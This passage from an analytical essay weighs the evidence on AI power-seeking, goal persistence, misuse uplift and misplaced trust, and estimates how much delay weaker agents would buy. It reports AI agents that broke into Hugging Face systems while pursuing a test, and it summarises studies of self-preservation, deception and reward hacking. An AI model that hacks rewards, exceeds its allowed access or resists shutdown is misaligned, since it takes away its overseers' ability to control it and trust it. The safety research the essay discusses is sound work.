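In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its post-training. Each time, they gave it the same 76 prompts about situations such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the kind of reasoning that theorists expect from a power-seeking AI.

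| Stage of training | Replies with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between replies | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

So reinforcement learning didn't steadily make the model worse. A version with 32 billion weights also ended lower than it began, going from 35.5% to 22.4%. The peak is less certain than the final drop, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of replies at step 200, little better than chance, but on 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, so if the model reasoned at greater length late in training, some replies may have ended before anything worrying appeared.

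More importantly, this training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems, rather than hours of work with tools in an environment full of obstacles. The study is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models seek power, but it has little bearing on Soares's claim.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closer to it by asking whether models fail consistently or at random. They ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

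error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, meaning it keeps producing the same wrong result, or from variance, meaning its results change from one attempt to the next. A model with a wrong goal should err mostly through bias. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Longer attempts at the same task were also less consistent than shorter ones. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

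A rise in the share of error that is random can be misleading, though. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a new one has 0.04 and 0.06. The random share rises from 25% to 60%, even though the new model's behavior is less random in absolute terms. The models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, are also much older than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. And a system can persist in pursuing a goal even if its methods are random. The agents in July got in each other's way, but they kept at it for days.

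*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested persistence through obstacles, which is what Soares means by wanting. While a model was writing a program in several steps, the researchers inserted the beginning of a line that led away from the next step, then checked whether the model returned to that step. Models with up to 72 billion weights did not do so reliably, at least when they couldn't write out their reasoning first. The researchers could often still read the next step from the model's internal signals, and amplifying these signals sometimes made the model return to it. These models are also weak at long tasks, so the result fits Soares's correlation. It is weak evidence about current agents, which do reason as they work.

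*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. This objection applies less to Soares's criterion than to most, since observers can count how often a system gets past obstacles. But they still have to choose the obstacles and decide what the target is.

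#### How good is the evidence overall?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to active loss of control, including agency, deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating). Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The evidence points toward the danger for most properties, but no study did well on whether its results would hold in real use. Both studies of self-preservation, for example, relied on artificial crises in which the model had been given a goal to protect.

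The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and it includes studies partly for their influence, which favors striking results. It also leaves out AIs that behave unpredictably but don't seek power, so it would exclude the accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect.

The Hugging Face break-in provides some of the evidence the review found missing, because it happened on real systems and nobody had asked the agents to do it. It greatly strengthens the evidence for reward hacking and for persistence on long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own, since the agents were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. Training on long unsupervised tasks probably makes models harder to stop, so doing less of it would probably help somewhat. An assistive metric would have this benefit only if it led developers to do less of that training.

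### Misuse is uplift for the wrong person

Researchers who worry about biological weapons measure a model's danger by how much it helps someone without training, which is an assistive metric. They give one group the model and another group only the internet, then compare the results.

In such a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work on five laboratory tasks with or without language models. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those who had only the internet. With so few successes, even a doubling of the success rate would usually have gone undetected. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success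 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but better models would create a problem for metric reform. A developer that trained its model to help beginners in a laboratory would be proud to see the 1.4 rise to 3, while a biosecurity researcher would be alarmed. The conflict is sharpest for beginners, because they often gain the most from AI and their lack of skill now protects everyone else. A developer could leave dangerous subjects out of the test and train the model to refuse them, but ordinary laboratory skills are useful for both medicine and weapons.

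Persuasion raises the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is excellent assistance for a charity, but a fraudster would gain just as much, and a score that counts only the client's results would be the same for both. To separate the two cases, the score would have to include what happens to the person being persuaded.

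Persuading someone doesn't require a model that can work alone for days, so weaker autonomy would do little to prevent misuse for persuasion. It would hinder a long automated hacking campaign more, at least until the attackers did the work of making the model autonomous. For a product that runs on the developer's own computers, screening users and refusing requests would probably protect people from misuse better than any change in how researchers score assistance.

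### Trusting the wrong answer

Assistive metrics most clearly improve safety when the danger is misplaced trust. Suppose a model gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. The person using it catches six of the ten mistakes, which leaves four. The next version gets 95 right but sounds so confident that the person catches only one of the five mistakes, which again leaves four. The model's solo score has risen from 90 to 95, but the person is no better off.

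A joint score would reveal this and give the developer a reason to make the model flag uncertain answers or show its work in a form people can check. A satisfaction rating might not, since people can be pleased with a confident wrong answer. Reducing autonomous capability could make AI more or less dangerous, because a weaker model makes more mistakes but people may watch it more carefully.

A one-hour test can't detect the slower problem that Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control. People may forget how to do work they no longer practice, and institutions may come to depend on decisions that nobody understands. Testing participants without help before and after a session, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, would detect some of the lost skill. But better assistants might speed up the problem, because people hand more decisions to an adviser they trust.

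### How much time would weaker agents buy?

If metric reform did leave models less capable of working alone, the benefit would be a delay, such as the month that a 16% cut bought in the earlier example. Suppose that METR's time horizon doubles every D months, and that reform cuts it once to a fraction f of what it would have been. The delay is then

D × log₂(1/f)

With a doubling time of four months, this gives:

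| Horizon after the cut | Delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 months, or under three weeks |
| 50% | 4 months |
| 20% | 9.3 months |

In the incentive model, switching rewards completely to assistance lowers autonomous scores. If time horizons fell by as much, the delay would be about two weeks when most useful training is general and nine months when most of it is specialized.

A slower rate of growth would matter more in the long run. If the doubling time rose from four months to five, horizons would grow 28-fold in two years instead of 64-fold, so they would be 2.3 times shorter. Models would reach the 64-fold level six months late, and each further year of progress at the old rate would add three months to the delay. The slowdown might be hard to notice at first, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's human timings could shift a single model's horizon by just as much.

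These figures are based on the assumptions that all the leading developers slow down together, that nobody converts an assistant into an agent sooner, and that danger arrives at a particular horizon. Such a delay alone doesn't prevent any harm, since the same models arrive later with the same faults.

OpenAI, for example, used its pause after the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen and test the security of its research systems, move staff to safety work, and train smaller models to see how they behaved before going on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) put the pause at two weeks, about as much time as a cut to 90% would provide.

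But OpenAI stopped in order to do this work. A delay caused by new metrics would come with no such plan, and developers would continue what they were already doing. According to Uuk and colleagues, capability research receives orders of magnitude more money than safety research. Nine months would be long enough to run some of the realistic tests that their review found missing, if someone paid for them and developers had to wait for the results.
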